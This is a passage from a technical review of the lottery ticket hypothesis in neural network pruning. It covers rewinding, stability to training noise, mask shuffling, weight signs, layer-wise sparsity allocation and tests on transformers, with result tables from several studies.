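Liu and colleagues also question whether a pruned network needs its trained weights. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks pruned by magnitude were usually about as accurate when trained from new random weights as when fine-tuned, given enough training, though fine-tuning was sometimes better at 95% sparsity. On ImageNet, fine-tuning was clearly better even at moderate sparsity. With 60% of its convolutional weights removed, ResNet-50 reached 76.09% accuracy when fine-tuned, 73.69% when trained from new random weights, and 74.91% when trained from new random weights for longer.

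They then compared masks from magnitude pruning with masks that removed weights at random at the same rate everywhere, training both from new random weights. The magnitude masks were far better on VGG networks. They were hardly better on some residual and densely connected networks, where magnitude pruning had removed nearly the same share of weights from each stage.

This suggests that the benefit came largely from how many weights each part of the network kept. Liu and colleagues tested the idea by recording the average pattern of surviving weights in each stage of a pruned VGG network, including their positions within the 3 by 3 filters. New masks built from those averages alone worked about as well as the originals. So when the starting weights are new, the choice of individual connections seems to matter little as long as the general pattern is right. Calling a subnetwork a winning ticket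 is a stronger claim, because a winning ticket pairs individual connections with their own starting weights.

### The failure on larger tasks

Gale and colleagues repeated both kinds of experiment on ResNet-50 with ImageNet and on their translation Transformer, at sparsities from 50% to 98%. They took masks from their best gradually pruned networks and trained the connections those masks kept, starting from either the original starting weights or new ones. For the Transformer, they trained five networks for each of five masks at every sparsity, and for ResNet-50, three networks for each of three masks.

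None of these networks matched the ones that Gale and colleagues had pruned during training, and the gap widened as sparsity rose. Doubling the number of training steps helped the networks with new weights, but not enough to close the gap. Gale and colleagues suggest that the tickets failed because the tasks and networks were larger than those Frankle and Carbin had used.

The experiment compared the sparse networks trained alone with the gradually pruned network, whereas the hypothesis refers to the full one. This difference matters little where pruning had reduced accuracy, because a network less accurate than the pruned one is then also less accurate than the full one. A more important limitation is that each mask came from a single gradual pruning run, without the repeated resetting and retraining used to find the smallest tickets in LeNet. The experiment is good evidence that tickets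 are hard to find at this scale, but it doesn't rule out that they exist.

### Why some tickets fail

Frankle and colleagues offered an explanation in 2020 that fits most of these results. Training involves chance even after the starting weights are fixed, because the network sees the images in a random order and with random crops and flips. They measured how much this chance affects the outcome:

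1. Train a network for k steps and make two copies of it.
2. Train both copies to the end, with different random orders and image changes.
3. Mix the two sets of final weights in varying proportions and measure the error of each mixture.

If the copies end with weights W₁ and W₂, a mixture is αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, with α between 0 and 1. These mixtures lie on a straight line between the two trained networks. Writing E for the error, the height of the barrier between them is

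max over α of E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½(E(W₁) + E(W₂))

A tiny network can illustrate what a barrier is. The network multiplies its input by ab, where a and b are its weights, and should return the input unchanged. It does this perfectly when both weights are 1 or both are −1. Halfway between these two solutions, both weights are 0 and the output is always 0, so the barrier between them is high. There is almost no barrier between a = b = 1 and the solution a = 2, b = 0.5, because their midpoint multiplies the input by 1.125.

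Frankle and colleagues call a network stable if the barrier is below two percentage points. Of the full networks they tested, only LeNet was stable from its starting weights. For the others, the error on the line between the copies rose to the level of random guessing.

They then tested magnitude-pruned subnetworks with the weights reset to their values at step 0. They pruned each network to the highest sparsity at which at least one rewinding point still gave full accuracy. This left 3.5% of the weights in LeNet, 16.8% in ResNet-20 at its standard learning rate, and 1.5% in both versions of VGG-16 below.

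| Network | Full | Magnitude mask, original weights | Magnitude mask, new weights | Random mask | Stable from step 0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 98.3 | 98.2 | 97.5 | 96.7 | Yes |
| ResNet-20, rate 0.01 | 88.8 | 89.0 | 84.7 | 85.7 | Yes |
| ResNet-20, standard | 91.7 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 88.6 | No |
| VGG-16, with warm-up | 93.4 | 93.2 | 90.7 | 90.1 | Yes |
| VGG-16, standard | 93.7 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 89.4 | No |
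| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1 | 73.7 | 73.4 | 73.1 | No |

The subnetworks matched the full network only when they were stable. Unstable subnetworks fell short by 3.2 points on ResNet-20, 2.8 on VGG-16 and 2.4 on ResNet-50, and starting from the original weights gave almost no benefit. On the standard VGG-16, the magnitude mask still beat the random one by about 1.5 points, so the choice of connections did help there.

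This explains the conflict over learning rates. A lower rate or a warm-up period makes the subnetwork stable from the start, so its original weights become useful. At the standard rate, the solution the subnetwork reaches depends on chance, and any advantage from its starting weights is lost.

### How much early training closes the gap

If instability is the problem, starting the subnetwork a little later should help, because the full networks all became stable early in training. Frankle and colleagues therefore rewound the surviving weights to their values at step k instead of step 0.

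| Network | Full network becomes stable | Pruned network becomes stable |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Step 2,000 (3% of training) | Step 500 (0.8%) |
| VGG-16 | Step 1,000 (1.6%) | Step 1,000 (1.6%) |
| ResNet-50 | Epoch 18 (20%) | Epoch 5 (5.5%) |
| Inception-v3 | Epoch 28 (16%) | Epoch 6 (3.5%) |

The pruned networks reached full accuracy when trained from about the same points at which they became stable. For ResNet-50, five epochs of training with all connections present were enough to close the 2.4-point gap. Gale and colleagues had failed to find tickets in this network, so their failure seems to have come largely from resetting the weights too far back.

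Random masks and reinitialised networks never matched the full network's accuracy at these sparsities, no matter how late in training the weights were rewound to. This is some of the best evidence for choosing connections by magnitude, because briefly training the full network first did not let just any set of connections reach that accuracy.

Magnitude masks have an advantage over random ones only in a middle range of sparsity. In ResNet-20, random masks matched the full network when more than 80% of the weights remained. Between 80% and 13.4%, only magnitude masks matched it, and below 13.4% no mask did. In VGG-16, which has far more surplus weights, the corresponding limits were 16.8% and 1.2%. Liu and colleagues tested VGG-16 with 20% of its weights, which is in the range where random masks usually suffice.

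The link between stability and accuracy is also a correlation, and it held closely over only part of the range, with 51.2% to 13.4% of the weights remaining in ResNet-20 and 6.9% to 1.5% in VGG-16. Stability isn't sufficient for full accuracy either, since LeNet's random subnetworks did not reach it despite having only a slight barrier between copies. On ImageNet, Frankle and colleagues tested only one sparsity per network because of the computation required.

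### Tickets found without magnitude

The hypothesis does not require the mask to come from weight sizes. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, which Tanay Arora and Christof Teuscher published in December 2025, describes a way to learn the mask directly. The method works as follows:

1. Train the full network for a short time, then freeze its weights.
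2. Give every weight the same probability of being kept, equal to the share of weights to keep.
3. Sample a mask from these probabilities. Its entries are mostly close to 0 or 1 but vary smoothly, so that gradient descent can adjust the probabilities.
4. Adjust the probabilities so that the masked network's predictions resemble the full network's, with a penalty if the mask keeps too many weights.
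5. After many such steps, keep the weights with the highest probabilities and train them from their frozen values.

To compare predictions, Arora and Teuscher use the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p_sparse log(p_sparse / p_full)

where the sum runs over the possible answers. It is large when the sparse network gives a high probability to an answer that the full network considers unlikely. Since the method adjusts all the probabilities together, it can take account of connections that duplicate each other, which a ranking by individual weights cannot.

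The search takes as long as one ordinary training run for ResNet-20, and half as long as one for ResNet-50. Here are the results against rewinding with magnitude pruning:

| Network | Weights left | Concrete Ticket Search | Magnitude with rewinding | Time for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 1.8% | 81.7% | 83.5% | 7.9 and 78.7 minutes |
| ResNet-20 | 0.7% | 74.0% | 68.3% | 7.9 and 95.2 minutes |
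| ResNet-20 | 0.3% | 58.8% | 55.7% | 7.9 and 108.3 minutes |
| ResNet-50 | 10% | 66.3% | 71.3% | 20.7 and 35.2 hours |
| ResNet-50 | 1% | 65.4% (top three) | 60.5% (top three) | 20.8 and 59.1 hours |

In the last row, an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the network's top three. For each network, magnitude did better at the lower sparsity and the learned mask did better beyond that. The full ResNet-20 reaches 92.1% and the full ResNet-50 reaches 74.8%, so none of the networks in the table is close to being a winning ticket. Arora and Teuscher acknowledge that their method cannot match rewinding at the sparsities where rewinding loses no accuracy. To save time, they removed about 54% of ResNet-50's remaining weights per round instead of the usual 20%, which may have put magnitude at a disadvantage.

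They also measured how well each ResNet-20 subnetwork reproduced the full network's behaviour just after pruning, before any further training. Subnetworks chosen by magnitude did worse on most of these measures than those chosen by every other method except random pruning, even at sparsities where they went on to train to the highest accuracy. The connections most useful for training a small network are evidently not the ones that best preserve the full network's behaviour.

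### Tests on transformers

Gale and colleagues failed to find winning tickets in the Transformer, but according to *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025), later work found them by rewinding the weights to an early point in training, as Frankle and colleagues had done for image networks.

In *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary and Bayesian versions of a small vision transformer, a ResNet-18 and a VGG11 on CIFAR-10. A Bayesian network represents each weight as a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, so it can express uncertainty. They pruned the networks through 20 levels, resetting the remaining weights to their original starting values each time, until about 1.2% of the weights were left.

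In almost all cases, the subnetworks performed as well as the full network up to about 90% sparsity. The Bayesian transformer improved until half its weights were removed, and declined only beyond 90%. Ranking weights by |μ| alone worked about as well as ranking them by |μ|/σ, which also favours weights with low uncertainty. Ranking them by √(μ² + σ²), which also favours weights with high uncertainty, worked badly on the transformer.

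The test has some weaknesses. Kuhn and colleagues report the highest test accuracy reached at any time during training, which overstates how well every network performs. Their error bars come from repeated predictions by the same trained network, so they do not show how much results would vary between training runs. CIFAR-10 is also a small task, so success on it is weak evidence that the method would work on large language models.

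*One Loop, Two Gains* (September 2026) tested larger vision transformers on photographs of places, but under easier conditions. The networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, some pruned connections could return in each round, and the first three blocks of each transformer stayed unpruned. Brief fine-tuning followed each cut. After the last round, the pruned DeiT-Small had 34.9% accuracy, compared with 35.6% for the full network and 28.6% for a random mask. For DINO ViT-S, the figures were 27.5%, 29.4% and 21.6%. Magnitude pruning was clearly better than random pruning, though the pruned DINO ViT-S was almost two points less accurate than the full network. Because the networks were pretrained, neither result shows that the surviving connections could have learned from scratch.

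The choice of connections may matter even less in pretrained language models. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a pretrained model contains many subnetworks suitable for reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and that picking parameters at random reliably finds one if the subset is large enough. In image networks trained from scratch, by contrast, random subnetworks fall behind. This difference fits the idea that the choice of connections matters less when the starting weights have had more training.

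### What a winning ticket says about its connections

A winning ticket shows that the connections whose weights were largest after the full network was trained are enough to learn the task, given the right starting values. The comparison with random masks shows that these connections work better than a typical set of the same size. Neither result rules out other good sets or shows that every connection in this one is needed.

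Although the starting weights are random, the mask records which weights grew large during many complete training runs on the same data. Frankle and Carbin suspect that the mask therefore has a structure suited to the task. A result from *One Loop, Two Gains* supports this. When the researchers found a mask using a small set of labelled photographs and then kept it fixed, the masked network fell steadily further behind the full network as they added more photographs. A network whose mask they updated after each addition kept up. The surviving connections are therefore trained alone only in the last run, after earlier runs with more connections present have determined which ones survive.

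For the same reason, finding a ticket doesn't save training by itself, but it could if many people used the same mask. Frankle and colleagues cite Morcos and others (2019), who showed that subnetworks found on one image task also worked on others, so one compute-intensive search might serve several tasks.

The compute used to train the full network also matters when the aim is simply a good small model. In one structured pruning experiment, *Small LLMs* trained a language model on 200 billion tokens, removed whole layers and retrained it on another 50 billion. The pruned model's perplexity on web text was 15.34, while a model of the same size trained from random weights on all 250 billion tokens reached a lower, and therefore better, 14.79.

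## Experiments that swap a ticket's mask, signs and starting weights

A winning ticket's mask determines how many weights each layer keeps and which ones, and each starting weight has a sign and a size. To find out which of these properties matter, researchers change one, leave the others alone as far as possible, and retrain the network. Frankle and Carbin kept a ticket's mask but drew new random starting weights. This changed the signs and sizes together, so they couldn't tell from the drop in accuracy whether the ticket had needed its original signs, sizes or both.

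| Swap | Changes | Stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| New starting weights | Signs and sizes | Mask |
| New sizes with the original signs | Sizes | Mask and signs |
| Mask shuffled within each layer | Which connections survive | Number kept in each layer |
| Mask shuffled across the network | Which connections survive, and how many in each layer | Overall sparsity |

### Other rules for choosing the mask

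Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, compared nine rules for choosing a mask. They used LeNet-300-100 and the three small convolutional networks from Frankle and Carbin's experiments, pruned in rounds, and averaged five runs. Apart from a random control, each rule scores a weight from its value before training, w₀, its value afterwards, w_T, or both. Three of the rules are:

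- Final magnitude, |w_T|, the usual rule.
- Growth in magnitude, |w_T| − |w₀|.
- Movement, |w_T − w₀|.

These can disagree completely. Of the following three weights, each rule ranks a different one highest:

| Start | End | Final magnitude | Growth | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 |

Choosing weights by growth worked as well as choosing them by final magnitude, and slightly better on Conv-2 and Conv-4. Choosing by movement could also match or beat the full network, as could keeping weights that were large both before and after training. Zhou and colleagues tested every rule alongside its opposite, such as keeping the smallest final weights. When a rule beat random masks, its opposite did worse than random.

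All nine rules kept the same number of weights in each layer, so layer allocation can't explain these differences. In these small networks, it clearly mattered which connections survived, but a large final size was not the only good sign of a useful one. Growth is similar to Sanh and colleagues' movement score, which had a much bigger advantage over magnitude on BERT.

### Keeping only the signs

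Zhou and colleagues then kept the magnitude mask but replaced the surviving starting weights. They drew new random values, shuffled the original values among the surviving connections in each layer, or gave every surviving weight in a layer the same size, with a positive or negative sign. None of these worked as well as the original weights. All three improved when each weight kept its original sign, and shuffled or constant sizes then worked about as well as the original ones.

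Their explanation is that gradient descent has trouble moving a weight across zero. In the earlier example of two duplicate connections, the weight that started at −0.2 could not learn alone, but could have from any positive value. A full network often has another connection with the right sign, but a sparse network may not.

The starting signs are random, so they contain no information about the task on their own. The mask makes them useful because pruning by magnitude keeps the weights that grew large, and those weights probably had signs that suited the task.

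Later work questioned whether signs are enough in larger networks. *Find A Winning Sign* (Oh, Baik and Lee, 2025) cites a 2020 experiment by Frankle and others in which copying a ticket's signs without its magnitudes gave worse results. Oh, Baik and Lee attribute this to normalisation layers. The scales in these layers nearly always stay positive, so their signs hold almost no information, and resetting their magnitudes loses what they learned.

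To test this, Oh and colleagues pruned a network on CIFAR-100 to about 9% of its weights using learning-rate rewinding. They kept the mask and the trained signs but drew new magnitudes for the weights. After retraining, the network reached a solution connected to the original one by a low-error path, but only if it had also kept its trained normalisation values. They then changed the original training so that the network could not rely on those values. On each pass, it used normalisation values at a random point between the current and initial ones. With the mask and signs from this procedure, newly initialised networks trained to nearly the full network's accuracy.

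These signs come from the end of training, whereas Zhou and colleagues used the signs from before training. Trained signs give the new network one extra piece of learned information per connection. The result therefore shows that the exact sizes of the weights can be replaced, but not that the network could have learned from its original random signs.

Sparse networks also seem to do better when training can change the signs of their weights more easily. *Sign-In to the Lottery* (2025) tests a different way of representing the weights during training. This method produced more sign changes in a ResNet-50 with a random mask at 90% sparsity, and sparse networks trained with it were consistently more accurate than those trained normally. The ResNet-50 also reached a flatter part of the loss surface, so the sign changes may not explain the whole gain.

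### Why zero suits the removed weights

Pruning both stops a weight from learning and sets it to zero. Zhou and colleagues separated these effects by freezing removed weights at their starting values. At most sparsity levels, this worked significantly worse than freezing them at zero, although it sometimes worked better when very few weights were left.

"Deconstructing Lottery Tickets" concluded that masking resembles training. Suppose one weight starts at 0.10 and trains to 0.02, while another starts at 0.05 and trains to 0.80. Magnitude pruning removes the first weight because its trained value is small, and setting it to 0 puts it close to that value. The second weight is kept and reset to 0.05. The mask has therefore moved the first weight in the direction that training took it, before any retraining.

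A weight that grows from 0.01 to 0.03 during training is still small enough to prune, but setting it to zero puts it further from its trained value than its starting value was. Zhou and colleagues therefore froze removed weights at zero if they had shrunk during training and at their starting values if they had grown. This matched ordinary pruning at low sparsity and beat it at high sparsity. It worked even better when they also started the surviving weights at zero if those had shrunk. Zeroing the same number of removed weights at random did significantly worse, and zeroing the ones that had grown was worse still.

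The controls support the explanation well, but the comparison with ordinary pruning is less fair because connections frozen at nonzero values still contribute to the output. Some of the gain at high sparsity could come from those extra connections.

### Masks on untrained networks

If masking resembles training, a mask alone should improve an untrained network. When Zhou and colleagues applied a magnitude mask to an untrained digit classifier, its accuracy rose from about 10% (chance) to nearly 40%. A rule favouring weights that ended training large and with their original sign did better. Replacing each starting weight with a constant of the same sign raised accuracy again, to 86% on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10.

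They also learned masks directly, using gradient descent to adjust each weight's probability of being kept while the weights stayed frozen. In the best version, they scaled up the surviving weights in each layer to make up for the missing ones. These are the highest average accuracies at any sparsity:

| Network | Same-sign mask, starting weights | Same-sign mask, signed constants | Learned mask, signed constants, rescaled | Trained weights |
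|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, MNIST | 79.3 | 86.3 | 98.0 | 97.7 |
| Conv-2, CIFAR-10 | 22.3 | 37.4 | 66.0 | 69.2 |
| Conv-4, CIFAR-10 | 23.7 | 39.7 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| Conv-6, CIFAR-10 | 24.0 | 41.0 | 76.5 | 78.3 |

The same-sign rule gave the highest accuracy when the weights were left untrained, but slightly lower accuracy than the ordinary magnitude rule once they were trained. The connections that make an untrained network most accurate are therefore not quite the best ones to train.

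Newer methods learn masks for larger networks. Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, multiply each frozen weight by an adjustable gate:

z = max(0, min(1, μ + ε))

Training adjusts μ, and ε is random noise that lets a closed gate reopen. After training, they keep the weights whose μ is above zero. On CIFAR-10, they reached 83.1% accuracy with a ResNet-50 at 91.5% sparsity, and 88% with a wider version at 90.5%. On MNIST, they reached 96% with LeNet-300-100 at 45% sparsity. They present this as a large improvement over an earlier method's 85%, but Zhou and colleagues had already reached 98.0% on the same architecture.

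Learning a mask is still training, since gradient descent adjusts one number for every weight. These results show how much a network can learn when training only chooses which connections to keep. They are weak evidence for choosing them by magnitude, because the learned masks don't depend on any weight having grown large.

### Shuffling a mask within its layers

Shuffling a layer's mask directly tests whether it matters which connections are kept. If the original mask keeps 500 of the layer's 5,000 weights, the shuffled mask keeps a random 500. In 2020, two teams found that many masks worked no better than their shuffled versions.

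In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tested four ways to choose a mask before training: magnitude, SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow, which scores a weight by the products of weight sizes along the paths through it. On four image networks, these methods were generally more accurate than ordinary random pruning but less accurate than magnitude pruning after training. Accuracy stayed the same or improved when the researchers shuffled the masks within each layer, or when they drew new starting weights. With GraSP, even keeping the connections it ranked worst did not change accuracy.

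These masks were useful because of how many weights they kept in each layer. Standard initialisation gives smaller weights to layers with more inputs, so a single threshold for the whole network removes more weights from those layers. When Frankle and colleagues started every layer with the same spread of weights, magnitude pruning before training did no better than random pruning. Singh and Liu (2021) add in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* that shuffling barely changes the distribution of surviving weights within each layer.

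Weight magnitudes become a better guide to which connections to keep as a network trains. When Frankle and colleagues trained the network for longer before pruning, the magnitude, SNIP and SynFlow masks improved and became more sensitive to shuffling. Random masks didn't improve, so the extra training alone was not the reason. This improvement is slow. On ResNet-20, the mask based on final magnitudes worked well with weights from step 1,000, but pruning by the weights' current magnitudes did not match it until step 25,000.

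Shuffling magnitude masks chosen at the end of training also reduced accuracy. In that test, however, the remaining connections kept their trained weights, so accuracy could have fallen either because the shuffled mask changed which connections were kept or because it removed many large trained weights.

Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, removed this problem by resetting the surviving weights to their original starting values. They used one-shot magnitude pruning on VGG-19 and a double-width ResNet-32, at the usual learning rate of 0.1. Shuffling the masks within each layer made no difference to final accuracy. They also chose masks using images with scrambled pixels and random labels, then trained the pruned networks on normal images. These networks performed as well as before, so the masks contained almost nothing specific to the task.

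They then replaced the masks with random ones, using a simple formula to set how many connections each layer kept. The final column of the table gives the results for magnitude pruning with learning-rate rewinding.

| Network | Sparsity | Magnitude mask, original weights | Random mask, chosen allocation | Magnitude mask, trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 (full: 93.70) | 90% | 93.66 | 93.77 | 94.14 |
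| VGG-19 | 95% | 93.39 | 93.42 | 93.99 |
| VGG-19 | 98% | 10.00 | 92.45 | 10.00 |
| ResNet-32 (full: 94.62) | 90% | 92.61 | 92.97 | 94.14 |
| ResNet-32 | 95% | 91.37 | 91.60 | 93.02 |
| ResNet-32 | 98% | 88.92 | 89.10 | 90.83 |

This is strong evidence that many supposed tickets owe their accuracy to layer allocation, but weaker evidence against real winning tickets. The reset ResNet-32 was already two points below the full network at 90% sparsity, so it was not a winning ticket. VGG-19 did match the full network at 90%, but it has so much spare capacity that a random mask with a sensible layer allocation did too.

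Moving the trained values to different connections lowered accuracy even though the mask stayed the same. When Su and colleagues shuffled these values among the remaining connections in each layer, the accuracy of ResNet-32 at 90% sparsity fell from 94.14% to 92.38%, about the same as with its original starting weights.

Shuffling masks that were chosen early sometimes lowers accuracy. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* reports that its learned masks for ResNet-20 lost accuracy when shuffled within layers, especially at high sparsity. These masks divided the kept connections among layers much as other methods' masks did, so their advantage probably comes from which individual connections they keep. In *Data-dependent Pruning to find the Winning Lottery Ticket*, Lévai and Zombori (2020) found that masks from trained VGG networks beat masks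 from untrained ones by a wide margin. However, the researchers did not match how many connections the masks kept in each layer, so some of that margin may come from a better allocation across layers.

### How far a good layer allocation can go

For ResNets, Su and colleagues made the share of weights kept in layer l of an L-layer network proportional to

(L − l + 1)² + (L − l + 1)

and always kept 30% of the final fully connected layer. For five layers, the formula gives shares in the ratio 30 : 20 : 12 : 6 : 2, so early layers lose far fewer of their weights. For VGG networks, they divided by l² to make the shares fall faster.

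They also used this allocation with magnitude pruning, keeping the largest trained weights within each layer. At 98% sparsity, VGG-19 then reached 93.52% accuracy, whereas a single threshold for the whole network had reduced its accuracy to chance. On ResNet-32, the two allocations gave almost the same accuracy on CIFAR-10. Magnitude pruning within layers can therefore work well with a separately chosen allocation.

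Gadhikar, Mukherjee and Burkholz (2023), in *Why Random Pruning Is All We Need to Start Sparse*, explain why random masks can work. Suppose a random mask removes each connection with probability s. If any of q connections could serve the same purpose in the network, the mask removes all q of them with probability s^q. For a 99% chance that at least one survives, the network needs 7 candidates at 50% sparsity, 44 at 90% and 459 at 99%. Gadhikar and colleagues prove that a randomly pruned network can represent any given smaller network if it is wider by a factor of about 1/log(1/s), and that some networks need this much extra width.

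The proof is about what a network can represent, not whether gradient descent will find it. But it is consistent with the experiments, in which random masks do well in oversized networks and fall behind at extreme sparsity.

The allocation also has to suit the network. One scheme keeps the same number of weights in every layer where possible. In LeNet-300-100 at 90% sparsity, that means about 8,900 weights in each of the first two layers and all 1,000 in the output layer. Another scheme keeps a share p of the weights in the first layer, p² in the second and p³ in the third. At the same sparsity, this would leave only one or two connections in the output layer, which has to distinguish ten digits.

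### When the original starting weights help

Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets*, tried to settle the disagreement over starting weights by varying the learning rate and training time. For ResNet-20 at a learning rate of 0.005, they compare these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Training time | Full network | Original starting weights | New starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
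| About 78 epochs | 88.0 | 87.1 | 80.3 |
| 160 epochs | 89.6 | 87.4 | 82.9 |

The original weights are much better than new ones in both rows. But the ticket nearly matches the full network only when training is short, and a full network trained at a learning rate of 0.1 reaches 92.3%. Ma and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test, which on CIFAR-10 requires a ticket to come within half a point of the best full network and to beat new starting weights at any learning rate by more than half a point. They found no clear example in any network or dataset they tried, although MobileNet-v1 at 83.2% sparsity came close. Most networks passed on small datasets when they only had to match the full network at the same learning rate.

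Besides making the target easier to reach, the low learning rate also improved the sparse networks themselves. At 91.4% sparsity, the best ResNet-20 ticket reached 89.7% accuracy with a mask found at a rate of 0.01, but only 87.4% with a mask found at 0.1. For the networks that Liu and colleagues tested, however, higher rates gave better sparse networks.

Ma and colleagues also measured how many of the starting weights in the largest 10% were still in the largest 10% after training. The overlap was above chance at low learning rates and close to chance at higher ones, where the original weights stopped helping. *Lottery Ticket Preserves Weight Correlation* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion and questions the value of tickets that appear only when the learning rate is too low. Both papers mainly concern weights reset to step 0. Ma and colleagues also found that rewinding to a later step helped.

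### How a mask leads training back to a good solution

It is odd that a mask chosen at the end of training helps a network that restarts near the beginning. Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, explain this with the geometry of the error. They studied ResNet-20, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, using rewinding and removing 20% of the remaining weights in each round. A successful round works like this:

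1. Training ends at a solution inside a region of low error.
2. Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero and keeps them there, so later training can only search a slice of the original space.
3. Because those weights were small, the slice lies close to the solution and still passes through the low-error region.
4. Rewinding returns the survivors to their early values. The new starting point differs from the previous round's only in the weights just removed.
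5. Training can tolerate a change of that size and ends up in the same region, now with fewer weights.

To illustrate the third step, suppose a network has two trained weights, 1 and 0.1, and its error is low anywhere within 0.3 of that point. Setting the second weight to zero moves the network by only 0.1, so it stays in the low-error region. If the first weight is held at zero instead, the network remains at least 1 away from the trained point whatever the second weight is, so retraining cannot reach the region.

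Paul and colleagues tested this by measuring the error along a straight line between the solutions from successive rounds. At higher sparsities, they found no barrier as long as both solutions matched the full network's accuracy. A barrier appeared at the sparsity where pruning began to reduce accuracy. They also moved the rewound weights in a random direction by the same distance as the mask had moved them. In the rounds that produced matching networks, training still returned to the same region. This tolerance is stronger than stability to data order, because the starting weights change as well.

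The region also limits how much one round can remove. Paul and colleagues approximate it as an ellipsoid with radius r_i in direction i. If pruning moves the network a distance R, a random slice should still meet the region as long as the share of weights removed is below the average of

r_i² / (R² + r_i²)

Pruning can remove up to half the weights if every radius equals R, but only a tenth if every radius is a third of R. The region gets narrower in successive rounds, which explains why removing most of the weights at once often fails. In one CIFAR-100 experiment, adjusting the share of weights removed in each round reached the same sparsity in 7 rounds instead of 11.

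The formula predicted the limit for random pruning well. Magnitude pruning could remove slightly more weights, partly because the error rose more slowly in the direction of the smallest weights than in a random direction. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that equal disturbances did more harm when applied to larger weights. It is also compatible with Saleem and colleagues' claim that the smallest weights do not lie in the flattest directions.

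Retraining then has to produce new small weights for the next round to remove. Paul and colleagues found that weight rewinding and learning-rate rewinding both produced them, while fine-tuning produced fewer. Lévai and Zombori saw few new small weights in the last convolutional layer of VGG even after resetting, but they removed half the weights per round and reset the rest to their values at step 0.

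### Moving a mask to a different network

A mask that steers training toward one low-error region may be useless in a network that is moving toward another. Hidden units have no fixed order, so two networks can learn the same features in different units. If unit 3 detects an edge in network A and unit 8 detects it in network B, a mask from A keeps the wrong connections in B.

Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, correct for this by reordering the mask. They train networks A and B in full, pair the units that respond most similarly to the training images, and rearrange A's mask to match B. They then return B to an early point in its training and retrain it from there with the reordered mask. On VGG11, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, this worked better than using A's mask unchanged. On ResNet-20, the advantage grew with sparsity, and wider networks gave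 better matches.

The original and reordered masks keep the same number of connections in each layer, in the same pattern apart from the order of the units. The difference in accuracy must therefore come from how the mask lines up with B's weights. This is some of the clearest evidence that individual connections matter, though only in relation to a particular set of starting weights.

The method does not reduce the compute needed for sparse training, because it needs a fully trained copy of B to find the right order. Both the method and A's own ticket worked poorly from step 0. Paul and colleagues found that an error barrier could separate the full network's solution from the sparsest matching one, but Adnan and colleagues found that the barrier stayed small once they corrected the spread of the units' outputs, which shrinks when two networks are averaged.

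### How much depends on each part

Kuhn and colleagues also compared most of these swaps on their three image networks, in both ordinary and Bayesian versions. They either drew new starting weights or shuffled the mask in one of three ways: across the whole network, with the same sparsity in every layer, or within each layer, keeping that layer's sparsity.

The unaltered tickets always performed best. On ResNet-18 and VGG11, new starting weights and shuffling within layers both came close, with new weights slightly ahead. The two shuffles that changed how many connections each layer kept removed the ticket's advantage. On the transformer, every swap did about equally badly, so the network needed both its mask and its original weights. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks have a structure suited to images, while a transformer has to learn one. This explanation is still a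 guess because they tested only one small transformer on one small dataset.

Another experiment moved tickets from ordinary networks into Bayesian ones, reusing the mask and setting the mean of each weight's distribution to the ordinary network's weight. On ResNet-18 and VGG11, the moved tickets were about as accurate as those found by a full Bayesian search, but the moved transformer ticket did not match the accuracy of the ordinary one.

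The number of connections kept in each layer therefore seems to account for most of a ticket's advantage in convolutional networks with spare capacity, and for nearly all the value of the older methods that choose masks before training. The choice of connections within each layer matters more as spare capacity runs out, provided the starting weights still lead training towards the region where the mask was found. In small networks, the signs of the starting weights matter more than their sizes, and a single constant can replace all the sizes. In deeper networks, the original random weights often help very little at standard learning rates, and the useful starting weights are those the network reaches after some training. A large final weight thus marks a connection that was useful from one starting point but may be useless from another.

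## Examinations of what pruned networks keep and lose

Most of the experiments so far evaluate a pruned network by its average accuracy. Researchers have also looked at which connections survive, what the remaining units respond to, and which examples the network starts getting wrong after pruning.

### Patterns in the surviving connections

Han and colleagues found that the surviving first-layer connections of LeNet-300-100 were concentrated at the centre of the image. Their plot shows the 784 pixels in order along one side. The connections form 28 bands, one for each row of the image, and thin out at the top and bottom rows.

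The central connections were easy to identify as the ones to keep. Pixels near the border are almost always zero, and the gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to its input. The loss therefore hardly changes the weights on those pixels, and weight decay shrinks them towards zero. The plot shows that magnitude pruning removed connections to inputs that carry no information, but it doesn't show how well the method ranked the connections to informative pixels.

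Pellegrini and Biroli (2021), in *Sifting out the features by pruning*, found that iterative magnitude pruning left a fully connected network with local receptive fields, meaning early-layer units that each read only a small patch of the image. Convolutional networks have this structure by design, but a fully connected network starts with no information about which pixels are neighbours. The units that read small patches were particularly important for the network's performance, and the next layer tended to combine patches that were close together and had similar patterns.

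### How pruning could produce local receptive fields

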